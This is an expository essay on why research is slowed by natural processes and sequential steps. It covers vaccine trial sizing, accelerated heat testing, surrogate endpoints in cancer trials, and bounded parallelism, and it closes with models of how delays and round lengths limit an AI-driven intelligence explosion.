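Studies that measure σ over longer periods tend to find higher values, perhaps because firms need years to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, in which case the higher, long-run value would apply almost immediately. This is plausible for changes to software, but less plausible where the new method itself needs large-scale testing, because the tests use scarce computing power and large training runs take time.

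Forecasts that cover several years need realistic construction times. A new chip plant takes four to five years to build, so the six-year simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues is long enough for companies to finish the plants they order at the start, but not a second generation that depends on what the first one produces.

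## Processes that run at nature's speed

A company can finish a chip plant sooner by hiring more crews or planning the work better, but some delays in research come from the thing being studied. Cells divide, infections spread and insulation breaks down at natural rates, and spending more on the experiment doesn't change those rates.

The speed of a process is fixed only for a given material or organism under given conditions. Researchers can often run many copies at once, raise the temperature, switch to an organism with a shorter life cycle, or measure an early sign of the result they want. Each of these can save years but can also produce a wrong answer.

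### Trading people for time

In a vaccine trial, some volunteers receive the vaccine and others a placebo. Everyone then goes about normal life while the researchers count who falls ill. If nobody does, the researchers learn nothing about protection, however many people they enrolled. With n volunteers who each have a yearly chance h of catching the disease, the number of cases after t years is roughly

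D = n·h·t

Suppose the trial needs 164 cases and the attack rate h is 1% a year. Then n·t has to reach 164/0.01, or 16,400 person-years. The company can follow 16,400 people for a year or 65,600 people for three months. Each volunteer's daily chance of infection is the same in both trials.

The 164 figure comes from Pfizer's protocol for testing the COVID-19 vaccine it developed with BioNTech. Efficacy here is one minus the ratio of the illness rate in the vaccine group to the rate in the placebo group. The trial would succeed at 164 cases if at most 53 were in the vaccine group, an efficacy of about 52%. Pfizer's statisticians set that threshold so that a pass would make them almost certain the true efficacy was above 30%. They also planned earlier analyses at 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases, and at the first of these, six or fewer cases in the vaccine group would have been enough. A vaccine that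 was really 60% effective had an 87% chance of passing at one of the analyses, and one that was 70% effective was nearly sure to pass. Because the analyses were scheduled by case count, their dates depended on the epidemic.

The simple formula doesn't account for a good vaccine preventing the cases that researchers are waiting for. If half of the volunteers have 95% protection, almost no cases occur among them, and reaching 164 cases at an attack rate of 1% takes about 31,000 person-years.

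In the real trial, the wait was short because placebo recipients were falling ill at a rate of about 7% a year. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* reports eight cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, among about 44,000 participants. Those 170 cases had appeared less than four months after the first volunteer enrolled, when people in the main analysis had been observed for an average of six or seven weeks. At an attack rate of 1% a year, they would have needed about 11 months of observation each to produce as many cases.

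A company can enrol more volunteers in a vaccine trial, but it can't control how fast the disease spreads. *Challenge of conducting a placebo-controlled randomized efficacy study for influenza vaccine* describes a trial whose designers assumed that 4% of the placebo group would catch influenza and planned to enrol at least 6,213 people. The attack rate that season was low. By contrast, the designers of the trial behind *Safety and efficacy of the intranasal spray SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dNS1-RBD* expected to need 32,000 to 40,000 people to reach 150 cases, with a first analysis at 75. Infections rose so quickly that the count passed 150 before anyone could do the first analysis.

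When infections are rare, shortening a vaccine trial takes many more volunteers. According to *Safety and Reactogenicity of Canarypox ALVAC-HIV (vCP1521) and HIV-1 gp120 AIDSVAX B/E*, the designers of an HIV vaccine trial in Thailand assumed that 0.34% of the placebo group would become infected each year. At that rate, about 54 of 16,000 volunteers would become infected each year if the vaccine did nothing. The plan allowed for three years of follow-up after the vaccination period.

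Adding volunteers also stops shortening a trial at some point. Pfizer gave its two doses 21 days apart and counted only illnesses that began at least seven days after the second, so no volunteer's illness could count in the first 28 days. The table adds those 28 days to the simple formula, using 164 cases and an attack rate of 1%.

| Volunteers | Time for 164 cases to appear | Total, including the first 28 days |
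|---|---|---|
| 16,400 | 1 year | 13 months |
| 65,600 | 3 months | 4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 6 days | 34 days |
| 10,000,000 | 14 hours | 29 days |

Pfizer could not have applied for emergency authorisation after only 29 days, because the regulator required a median of two months of safety data after the second dose. A larger trial would not have produced that data any sooner.

### What a larger trial cannot show

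Enrolling more people can shorten a vaccine trial only because a volunteer can catch the disease on any day. It can't shorten the wait to measure protection after five years. Suppose two vaccines start at 95% efficacy, but one stays there for a decade and the other falls to 40% by the fifth year. A three-month trial would give the same result for both, whether it enrolled 65,600 people or 65 million.

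In December 2020, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed the duration of protection among the unknowns about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Pfizer had planned to take blood samples for two years after vaccination. But measuring how much illness a vaccine still prevents also requires a comparison group that stays unvaccinated, and the trial soon lost that group. From 14 December 2020, according to the FDA, trial staff began telling participants aged 16 and over which injection they had received and offering the vaccine to the placebo group. By 13 March 2021, Pfizer (2021) reported, 12,299 of the 13,132 placebo recipients aged 16 to 55 (94%) knew what they had received.

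Pfizer had told an FDA committee that the trial would keep enough statistical power even if it lost 20% of its placebo-controlled follow-up. Some committee members stressed the need for long-term safety data because no licensed vaccine had used this technology before. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* accepts that the vaccinations were necessary but concludes that they made a long-term blinded study of immunity impossible. Asking thousands of people to go without an effective vaccine for five years of a pandemic would have been hard to defend, so ethics limited the trial as much as biology did. Researchers could still compare people vaccinated at different times, which requires no placebo group, but they would have to wait five years to measure protection five years after vaccination.

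Many processes fall between infection, where doubling the number of people studied halves the time needed, and long-term protection, where adding people saves no time. If the share of people affected by time t grows in proportion to t^k, getting the same number of cases in a quarter of the time takes 4^k times as many people.

| How the share affected grows with time | Volunteers needed to finish in a quarter of the time |
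|---|---|
| In proportion to time, as with infections at a steady rate | 4 times as many |
| With the square of time | 16 times as many |
| With the fifth power of time | 1,024 times as many |
| Nobody is affected before a minimum delay, and the shorter study ends within it | No number is enough |

Many adult cancers become more common with age about as steeply as in the third row. A study of whether a chemical causes cancer can therefore save a little time by enrolling more people, but the number needed to save each further year soon becomes impractically large.

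### Heating things up

An engineer who must show that a component will last ten years can't test it for ten years before selling it. The usual answer is to heat it. Most chemical reactions run faster at higher temperatures, because more of the molecules have enough energy to react, and the Arrhenius formula gives the speed-up:

speed-up = exp[(E/k)·(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the activation energy, the energy barrier the molecules have to cross. The constant k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10^−5 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin. For a component that will work at 25 °C and goes into an oven at 85 °C, the temperatures are 298.15 and 358.15 kelvin, and their reciprocals differ by 0.000562. If E is 0.7 eV, E/k is about 8,120. Multiplying this by 0.000562 gives 4.56, and exp(4.56) is about 96, so ten years of wear at room temperature take 38 days in the oven.

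The result is very sensitive to E. If the true value is 0.5 eV, the speed-up is only 26-fold, and 38 days in the oven represent less than three years of use. The error can be more serious if the component can fail in several ways, because heat speeds up some of them much more than others. The lifetimes in this table are invented, but the speed-ups follow from the formula.

| Way of failing | Activation energy | Life at 25 °C | Speed-up at 85 °C | Life at 85 °C |
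|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wear | 0.7 eV | 10 years | 96 | 38 days |
| A reaction that matters only when hot | 1.2 eV | 100 years | 2,500 | 15 days |
| A process that heat barely affects | 0.2 eV | 5 years | 3.7 | 16 months |

Suppose a component is subject to both ordinary wear and the reaction that matters only when hot, and it fails after 15 days in the oven. An engineer who multiplies by 96 will predict a life of less than four years, although the component would really last ten. The company may then spend money preventing a failure that no customer would have seen.

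Suppose a component undergoes both ordinary wear and the process that heat barely affects. It survives 38 days in the oven, so the engineer predicts it will last ten years, but customers' units fail after five. This error is more dangerous because the test looks like a success.

Engineers can partly guard against both errors by testing at several temperatures to check that the speed-ups fit a single activation energy, and by opening the failed parts to see what went wrong. Neither precaution reliably detects a process too slow to show up in any of the ovens. A batch kept at room temperature would reveal it, but only after the five-year wait that the test was meant to avoid.

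Living things tolerate much less heat than electronics. A hen's egg takes about three weeks to hatch at 37.5 °C and would cook at 85 °C. Ginkgo's protein-making reactions ran at 30 °C, and a warmer incubator would speed them up only until the enzymes began to unfold.

Biologists can change other conditions, however. In a human challenge study, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. *An Intranasal Proteosome-Adjuvanted Trivalent Influenza Vaccine Is Safe, Immunogenic & Efficacious* describes two such studies of an influenza vaccine. The researchers expected at least half of the unvaccinated volunteers to fall ill, so groups of 20 to 28 people were enough to detect a 70% reduction in illness. The trial that relied on natural influenza also assumed 70% efficacy but needed thousands of people, partly because it had to meet a stricter standard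 by showing that efficacy was above 45%, but mostly because a smaller share of its participants was expected to fall ill.

Deliberate infection, like the oven, can give results that don't hold under ordinary conditions. Researchers choose the strain and the dose and usually infect healthy volunteers, so a vaccine may work in the study but protect frail people less well when they catch a different strain at home. Researchers also can't ethically infect people with a dangerous disease that they can't treat. Even with deliberate infection, they can test five-year protection only in people vaccinated five years earlier.

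### Borrowing a faster organism

Growing a billion human cells from a single edited cell takes thirty doublings, or about a month. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes in a rich broth, so it needs only ten hours. Laboratories therefore use bacteria to copy human genes. The copied DNA is as good as the original, but the proteins that bacteria make from it may not be. Human cells attach sugar chains to many of their proteins, which ordinary laboratory *E. coli* cannot do, and an antibody without its sugars may lose some of its functions. Manufacturers therefore usually make antibodies in mammalian cells, despite the slower growth.

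Short-lived animals speed up research on ageing in the same way. A nematode worm lives about three weeks, a fruit fly two or three months, and a mouse two or three years. In the time one person takes to reach 80, a laboratory could follow well over a thousand worm lifetimes in succession. But like the component in the oven, these animals have a different weakest part, so they don't die of the same things as people. Worms have no heart or blood vessels, and laboratory mice die of cancer far more often than of heart attacks. A drug that lengthens a mouse's life by delaying tumours may do little for a person whose arteries would have failed first.

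Even an unreliable substitute can help researchers choose which slow experiments to run. Suppose ten of 1,000 compounds would slow ageing in people. A worm test passes eight of the ten and, by mistake, 99 of the other 990. Researchers then have 107 candidates to try in people instead of 1,000, and about one in 13 will work instead of one in 100.

The worm test doesn't shorten any of those human trials. If there were enough money and volunteers to try all 1,000 compounds at once, the test would save a lot of money but no time. It saves time only because laboratories can't run every trial at once, so trials of useless compounds would delay trials of useful ones. Experiments on a short-lived organism remove the wait itself only when people accept their results as the final answer. People readily do so when the question is about the organism itself, as when a microbiologist studies how bacteria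 become resistant to an antibiotic.

### How trial length steers research money

Cancer research shows most clearly how slow processes affect investment. To win approval, a company usually has to show that patients live longer, which means waiting until enough of them have died to tell. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials that reported results in 2011. One enrolled men whose cancer had spread, about 20% of whom survive five years. It followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years. The other enrolled men whose cancer was still confined to one place, about 80% of whom survive five years. It followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. A private company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a government body, paid for the long one.

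Patents give companies a reason to prefer short trials. An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for one when they discover a compound, before the trials. Ignoring other delays, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves two. Regulators can extend patents to make up for some of the lost time. Managers may also be impatient, and Budish and colleagues can't say which explanation matters more.

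One study matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to other organs, about 6,000 for cancers still in one place, and fewer than 500 for cancer prevention. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, each ten-point rise in the five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

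This pattern could also arise because early cancers are harder to improve on or because their patients want new treatments less urgently. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where the FDA has long accepted evidence from blood cells and bone marrow in place of survival. These cancers had 112% more trials than others with the same survival rate, and those with better survival did not have fewer trials. Among cancers that kill quickly, where an early measurement saves little time, blood cancers had no more trials than the rest. This is good evidence that trial length caused the difference, because a general scientific advantage for blood cancers would have led to more trials there too.

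Long trials reduced both public and private research, but private research fell more. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 together lost 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. The estimate is rough because it assumes that research on other cancers would have responded to shorter trials as research on blood cancers did.

A slow process can therefore reduce the amount of research as well as delay its results. AI could make preventive drugs much cheaper to discover without shortening the 18-year trial. If it produced just as many drugs for late-stage disease, companies would probably test those first.

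### Measuring an earlier sign

The blood-cell counts in leukaemia trials are surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. For solid tumours, the common surrogates are the response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount) and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies).

In advanced cancer, surrogate endpoints save months rather than decades. *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points Rather Than Overall* (2019) examined 188 uses of 107 cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2006 to 2017. After adjusting for differences between the trials, it found that using response rate shortened a study by 19 months on average, and using progression-free survival shortened it by 11 months. Without the adjustment, trials using progression-free survival took a median of 31 months, compared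 with 33 for trials that measured overall survival. The savings could be much larger in early cancer, where patients live for many years, but they are no benefit if the surrogate gives the wrong answer about whether a drug helps.

Evidence on how well surrogates predict survival is mixed and often discouraging. Brooks, Campone and colleagues (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints for oncology drug approvals*, summarise the critics' case that surrogates often correlate poorly with clinical outcomes and are too weak a basis for approval. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* concludes that progression-free survival is very often not a valid surrogate for survival. Only a third of the trials it covers, and only 12% of those in breast cancer, used survival as their main measure. *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* argues that tumour shrinkage shows that a drug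 is active in the body but doesn't reliably predict that patients will benefit.

A drug can slow a tumour without lengthening life, for example because its side effects are severe or because the cancer grows back faster once it becomes resistant. But both groups in a trial may also live equally long even though the drug works, if patients in the comparison group receive it when their cancer worsens. The lack of a survival gain is therefore weaker evidence against a surrogate, such as tumour growth, than it first appears.

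Specialists disagree about surrogates even in blood cancers. According to Budish and colleagues, doctors and regulators regarded them as valid and uncontroversial, and the team's own data suggest that the extra research improved survival. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* reports that only 12% of blood-cancer trials used survival as their main measure, compared with 35% of trials in solid tumours, and describes this as a cause for concern. Long survival in some blood cancers may explain the choice, but the paper doesn't accept that it necessarily justifies it.

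Researchers also have to show that a surrogate works, and for a slow disease that takes as long as the disease does. The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer doctors, reports that Williams and her co-authors favour surrogates only where mainstream medicine already accepts them. Heart disease has such surrogates because of the Framingham Heart Study, which ran for decades. Later drug trials can use the study's results without repeating the wait.

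Old records can sometimes spare researchers that first wait. If people gave blood thirty years ago and someone has recorded who has died since, an AI system could search the samples this week for early signs of death. But a sign that predicts death may not cause it, so only a trial can show whether a drug that improves the sign also lengthens life.

### When nothing can replace the wait

None of these methods works well for human ageing. Suppose a company wants to know whether a drug lengthens life if people start taking it at 30. In a rich country, more than half of its volunteers will still be alive fifty years later. With more volunteers, the trial would record more early deaths, but many would be from accidents, which the drug wouldn't prevent. Nobody can safely make people age faster, mice die of different causes than people do, and no one has yet shown that a drug's effect on an early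 sign of ageing predicts its effect on lifespan. A trial in 75-year-olds would give an answer within several years, but it would only show the effect of starting the drug at 75.

Slow ecological change is a little easier to study. An ecologist who wants to know how a forest develops over 300 years can compare forests that are now 10, 100 and 300 years old. This works if the old forests began the same way as the young ones, which is hard to check, since the climate and the mix of species may have been different. Ecologists can also heat a plot of ground, but a few warm years show how the present trees respond, not which species will replace them.

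Some astronomical events are so rare that astronomers can only wait for them. Surveys find enough exploding stars in distant galaxies to study most questions about them. But present detectors can pick up the burst of neutrinos, particles that escape from the star's collapsing core, only when the star is in our galaxy or very near it. Astronomers expect only a few such explosions a century in our galaxy. More detectors would collect more neutrinos from the next one but would not make it happen sooner, and a detector that is switched off when the burst arrives cannot record it later.

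DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, considers what would limit science if machines did nearly all the work that can be done on a computer. He argues that automation can shorten the preparation around a measurement but can't supply a unique observation on demand. He expects automated laboratories to help most where samples and procedures can be standardised, and less in fields that depend on unique observations, expeditions or large facilities. Pure mathematics and parts of computer science avoid this limit because a computer can do both the search and the checking.

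DeBardeleben doesn't estimate how much of science depends on waits that nobody can shorten. A count of today's projects would probably underestimate it, because long waits discourage people from starting such projects. The registry that Budish and colleagues used had fewer than 500 trials of cancer prevention, compared with more than 17,000 for recurrent cancers.

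## Steps that must happen in sequence

A drug trial with a five-year follow-up has one long wait. Most research projects have several shorter waits, some of which can't overlap because one step needs the result of the step before. A project's serial time is the time taken by its longest chain of dependent steps, which is how long the project would take with as many people and machines as it could use.

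### The longest chain

Suppose a laboratory wants to make a battery last longer. It has 40 recipes for the liquid inside, and a team needs a week to screen each one. Machines then charge and discharge cells containing the best recipe for ten weeks, unattended. To interpret the results, the laboratory needs software that would take one team 12 weeks to write. Revising the recipe takes one team four weeks, and the revised cells then need another ten weeks of charging and discharging.

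```
Screen recipes --> Test cells --> Revise recipe --> Test cells again

^
Write software ------------------------+
```

Several teams can split the screening, software and revision work, but screening and revision each still take at least a week. The teams write the software while the first cells are charging.

| Teams | Screening | First test | Revision | Second test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
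| 1 | 40 weeks | 10 weeks, plus 2 to finish the software | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 66 weeks |
| 2 | 20 weeks | 10 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 42 weeks |
| 4 | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 week | 10 weeks | 31 weeks |
| 40 | 1 week | 10 weeks | 1 week | 10 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1 week | 10 weeks | 1 week | 10 weeks | 22 weeks |

The sequential steps take 22 weeks, and adding teams beyond forty doesn't shorten them. Two teams already finish the software before the first test ends, so writing it faster would not produce the final result sooner. More test machines would let the laboratory try more recipes at once, but each cell would still charge for ten weeks.

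Amdahl's law sets the same kind of limit when programmers spread a program over many computers. In an example from a 2019 book by Vivek Kale, 99% of a program's work can be split into independent parts, yet 100 computers run it only about 50 times faster than one.

A laboratory can stockpile reagents in a quiet year and use them in a busy one, but it can't store time. If its test machines stood idle last spring, it can't recover those weeks. It can't buy time from another laboratory either, because two laboratories that each wait ten weeks get two results after ten weeks, not one result after five.

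People can change the number of steps in the chain and the length of each step. The battery laboratory could stop a test after five weeks if early wear predicts later wear, with the same risks that surrogate endpoints carry in medicine. It could also avoid waiting for a result by testing every possible next recipe in advance. Suppose each test has ten possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different revised recipe. If the laboratory tests all ten revised recipes alongside the original, it finishes two rounds in the time of one, but runs 11 tests instead of two. Finishing three rounds in that time takes 111 tests, and finishing six takes 111,111.

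Spending more can therefore save some serial time, but each further round costs about ten times as much as the one before. Guessing ahead also requires a complete list of possible outcomes, and experiments are often most useful when they produce a result nobody listed.

### How much research can run at once

The idea equation sets no minimum time for steps that must happen in sequence. Even when λ is well below 1, enough research effort can produce any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. For example, a technology that improves by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. At λ = 0.5, the equation implies that about 3.4 trillion times as much research effort would double it in ten minutes, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

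Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. His example is a robot factory whose engineers are trying to produce robots faster or more cheaply. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools.

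His paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026) adds a term for this to the standard model. Effective research input is the smaller of two quantities. One is the raw research input, R. The other, P, is how much input researchers can use at once with current "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and putting the results together. In the idea equation, min(R, P) takes the place of R:

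dA/dt = δ·min(R, P)^λ·A^(1−β)

The limit P resembles a complementary input with σ = 0, but research can raise it. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would let engineers test many changes in parallel. Trammell also cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI systems so that one project can use more computing power at a time. He thinks P has usually grown fast enough that a shortage of research inputs mattered more than the limit itself. Automated research could make the limit matter more by increasing R very quickly.

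Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. AI systems working on research tasks have used about 500,000 tokens for what a person does in a working day. At that rate, the computers could do the daily work of about 20 million people, with an uncertainty range of two million to 200 million. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. If P for AI research lies between the current workforce and the automated one, it would start to bind soon after full automation.

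Trammell argues that AI research can't absorb unlimited effort, partly because experiments have serial depth, meaning that a computation often has to wait for an earlier one to finish. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. A company also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible setting of a model's parameters at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and a device that held them all using today's storage would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

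The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they work on different things and learn from each other's results. AI systems have advantages here, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and records. Trammell expects these advantages to cause a large jump in P when machines replace people, followed by slower growth. But copies of one system also share its biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have, although he expects later AI teams to be more varied than human ones.

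### Three cases for an automated workforce

Most arguments about accelerating AI research depend on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. (This r is not the rate at which machines build machines in the construction examples.) Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort R grows in proportion to the software level A, because better software means more AI researchers. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues on this basis that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

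Researchers estimate r from past growth. When technology grows at a steady rate, r (λ/β) equals technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort grew by 40% a year and software by 60%, r would be 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this ratio is exact only while growth is steady, and they don't expect growth to stay steady once AI substantially improves itself.

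Chan and colleagues use three AI research areas, with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval extends below 1 in two of them, and in one of those it runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The calculations below use r = 1.386 as an example, which follows from average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

Trammell distinguishes three cases by how quickly P rises. To put numbers on them, suppose that P limits research from the start and that each 1% improvement in software raises P by φ%. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λφ−β). The last column compares this growth rate after a thousandfold improvement in software with the rate at the start.

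| How fast the limit P rises | φ | What happens | Growth rate, compared with 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | 1 | Growth accelerates as in the standard model | 15 |
| More slowly than inputs, but faster than ideas get harder | 0.85 | Growth accelerates more slowly | 3.5 |
| Just fast enough to offset the harder ideas | 0.72 | Growth is exponential | 1 |
| More slowly still | 0.5 | Growth fades | 0.12 |

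The first three rows are Trammell's three cases, and the fourth follows from the same equation. In the third row, automation can still raise the growth rate once, for instance through the jump in coordination, but it doesn't make the rate climb indefinitely. An estimate of r below 1 rules out an explosion in either model, because a limit on parallel work can only slow research down. An estimate above 1 doesn't settle whether an explosion occurs once that limit is included.

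*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a milder version of the same limit. A fast-growing population of AI researchers might take on the most easily divided tasks first, leaving work that is harder to split up for the researchers added later, so λ would fall as the workforce grows. If λ stays at 3/4 and β = 2.4, a conservative assumption about the number of AI researchers gives about 50-fold better technology after a decade, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. A falling λ would reduce that figure by an unknown amount.

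To measure the limit, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. One candidate problem is making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could see when extra agents start duplicating work and whether better coordination tools postpone that point.

A thousand agents may achieve less than ten times as much as a hundred because they get in each other's way, or because they have already used up the easy ideas. The experiment has to separate these effects, and could do so by comparing a thousand agents working for a week with a hundred working for ten weeks. Both groups have the same number of agent-weeks and start from the same code, so if the larger group gets less far, the loss comes from working in parallel. The paper also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If they work independently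 of each other, people could have found them all at once, but if each depends on earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order.

Small models are a convenient but biased test of how useful many agents would be. NanoGPT trains quickly, so experiments that must run in sequence finish quickly too. A group that could make good use of a thousand agents on NanoGPT might have much less use for them when each important experiment takes months.

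### Rounds of improvement

Even if AI research could absorb any number of researchers, improvements would still arrive in rounds. The efficiency of training software now doubles about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stays at 1.386 after full automation, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

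If the same arithmetic continued, the twentieth doubling would take 19 hours, the thirtieth would take less than 80 minutes, and software would become infinitely good 19 months after the start. Chan and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model no longer holds, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines the generation time of a feedback loop as the time one round takes, from an AI system to the improved system it helps to build. Epidemiologists use the same term for the time between one infection and the infections it causes.

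Suppose no round ever takes less than some minimum. Only a finite number of rounds can then happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite improvement, so the total is finite too. This is true however large the improvements become. Ord's theorem adds that growth reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity, only under two conditions:

- The generation times get short so quickly that infinitely many rounds have a finite total length.
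- The improvements from all those rounds add up to infinity.

An early example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and then AI systems running on them take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the AI systems now think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord accepts the arithmetic but thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

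Meeting the conditions for a singularity is a poor guide to how fast progress is in practice. Suppose the rounds of a process last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so there is no singularity. In a second process, the rounds shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth round adds only 1/n to A. This process does reach infinity, but only after about a century. For a forecast of the next decade, the first process matters more, even though it has no singularity.

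### What a floor does to growth

Suppose a round of AI development now takes 13 weeks and each round is 10% shorter than the last. With no minimum length, infinitely many rounds fit into 130 weeks. If no round can take less than a week, rounds stop getting shorter after the 25th, which ends in week 121. In the remaining nine weeks the laboratory completes nine more rounds instead of infinitely many.

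Growth after that depends on the gain per round. If each round adds the same amount to A, growth becomes linear. If each round improves A by the same proportion, growth becomes exponential, which Ord considers quite plausible. At 20% a round and one round a week, the growth rate would be constant, but software would still improve about 13,000-fold a year.

On this view, AI progress in an intelligence explosion would start at the exponential rate that human research sustains, speed up while rounds become shorter, and settle at a much faster exponential rate once rounds can't shrink any further. It would eventually level off because of physical limits or some limit of the method. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of human-speed progress each year.

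Rounds vary widely in length. Designing a successor to the machines that print the finest patterns on chips takes decades, while designing a better way of training models takes months. Rewriting a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds. Ord argues that these short loops don't remove the useful minimum time for progress, because each improves only a small part of the system. A model that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold will probably run out of improvements soon, because the model itself stays the same.

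This reply seems right for scaffolds, but it is a judgement that the theorem does not prove. A medium-length loop, such as further training of an existing model, might matter more. The relevant floor is the length of the shortest loop that can keep producing improvements without help from slower loops, and nobody has measured it.

### What a fixed delay does

In the discussion above, the gain per round was an assumption. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, instead put a delay into the idea equation and let the equation determine the gains. Suppose AI researchers run on software that is D months old, because training and deploying a new system takes that long. The difficulty of new ideas depends on the latest software. With c and k as constants, this gives

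dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·[k·A(t−D)]^λ

Writing B for A^β removes the latest software from the right-hand side:

dB/dt = C·B(t−D)^r, with C = β·c·k^λ

During the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on software that existed before the start, so B rises by a finite amount. During the next D months, it depends only on the values of B from the first D months, so B stays finite again. The same argument applies to every later period, so any fixed delay above zero rules out a singularity, whatever the value of r.

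Growth can still be extremely fast. If r is above 1, then after a long time each delay multiplies log A by about r. So log A grows exponentially at the rate (log r)/D, and the time it takes to double is

D·(log 2)/(log r)

With r = 1.386 and D = 3 months, log A doubles in 6.4 months. Software that had improved 100-fold would reach 10,000-fold about six months later, 100 million-fold six months after that, and 10^16-fold after another six. The next table gives the doubling time of log A for other values.

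| Delay | r = 1.2 | r = 1.386 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 27 days | 15 days | 8 days |
| 3 months | 11.4 months | 6.4 months | 3.2 months |
| 1 year | 3.8 years | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |

The doubling time is proportional to the delay, so halving the delay halves the doubling time, whether the delay is a week or a year. When r is close to 1, a small error in r changes the calculated doubling time a lot.

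These are long-run rates, and growth in the first years is different. The next table shows software quality from a starting value of 1, with r = 1.386 and an initial growth rate that would double it every 4.5 months. The middle column gives the solution of the delayed equation for a three-month delay. In the last column, each three-month round improves software by 59%, which also doubles it every 4.5 months.

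| Months | No delay | Three-month delay | Three-month rounds of 59% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 18 | Infinite since month 17 | 13 | 16 |
| 24 | – | 52 | 40 |
| 36 | – | 4,800 | 256 |

(The singularity comes in month 17 here and not in month 19 because growth speeds up during the first doubling, which takes only 3.9 months.)

For the first year and a half, the delayed feedback produces less progress than the fixed gains, because the AI researchers start out using old software while ideas get harder. Afterwards it produces more, because each round starts with a much larger workforce and so yields a larger gain. After three years, log A is still growing more slowly than its long-run rate. Anyone judging from the first year or two could easily mistake the accelerating process for an ordinary one.

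The last two columns have the same three-month wait. With bounded gains, growth stays exponential forever, whereas with gains that rise as the workforce grows, log A grows exponentially. A forecaster can't tell which to expect from the length of the wait. The forecaster needs to estimate how much better a system researchers can design during one wait if they can do far more thinking but have no results yet from the system in training.

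The theorem applies to feedback that passes entirely through the delay, and Li and colleagues caution that it doesn't cover systems with an additional, instantaneous channel. If AI systems could also improve themselves without delay, and that feedback were strong enough to accelerate on its own, the equation could have a singularity again. In Ord's terms, no channel is truly instantaneous, so even the fast one would have a minimum time, but a minimum of minutes would not slow progress much in practice.

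A fixed delay also rules out a singularity in the paper's version where improvements arrive at random times. Physical limits would eventually stop the growth in the table anyway. Li and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

### How long a round takes in AI development

The obvious candidate for D is the training run. Chan and colleagues regard it as the most significant time-intensive process in AI research and say current runs can last three months or more. In a run, the computers process a batch of examples, adjust the model's parameters, and use the adjusted model for the next batch. More chips can process a larger batch at once, which helps up to a point, but each adjustment must still wait for the previous one.

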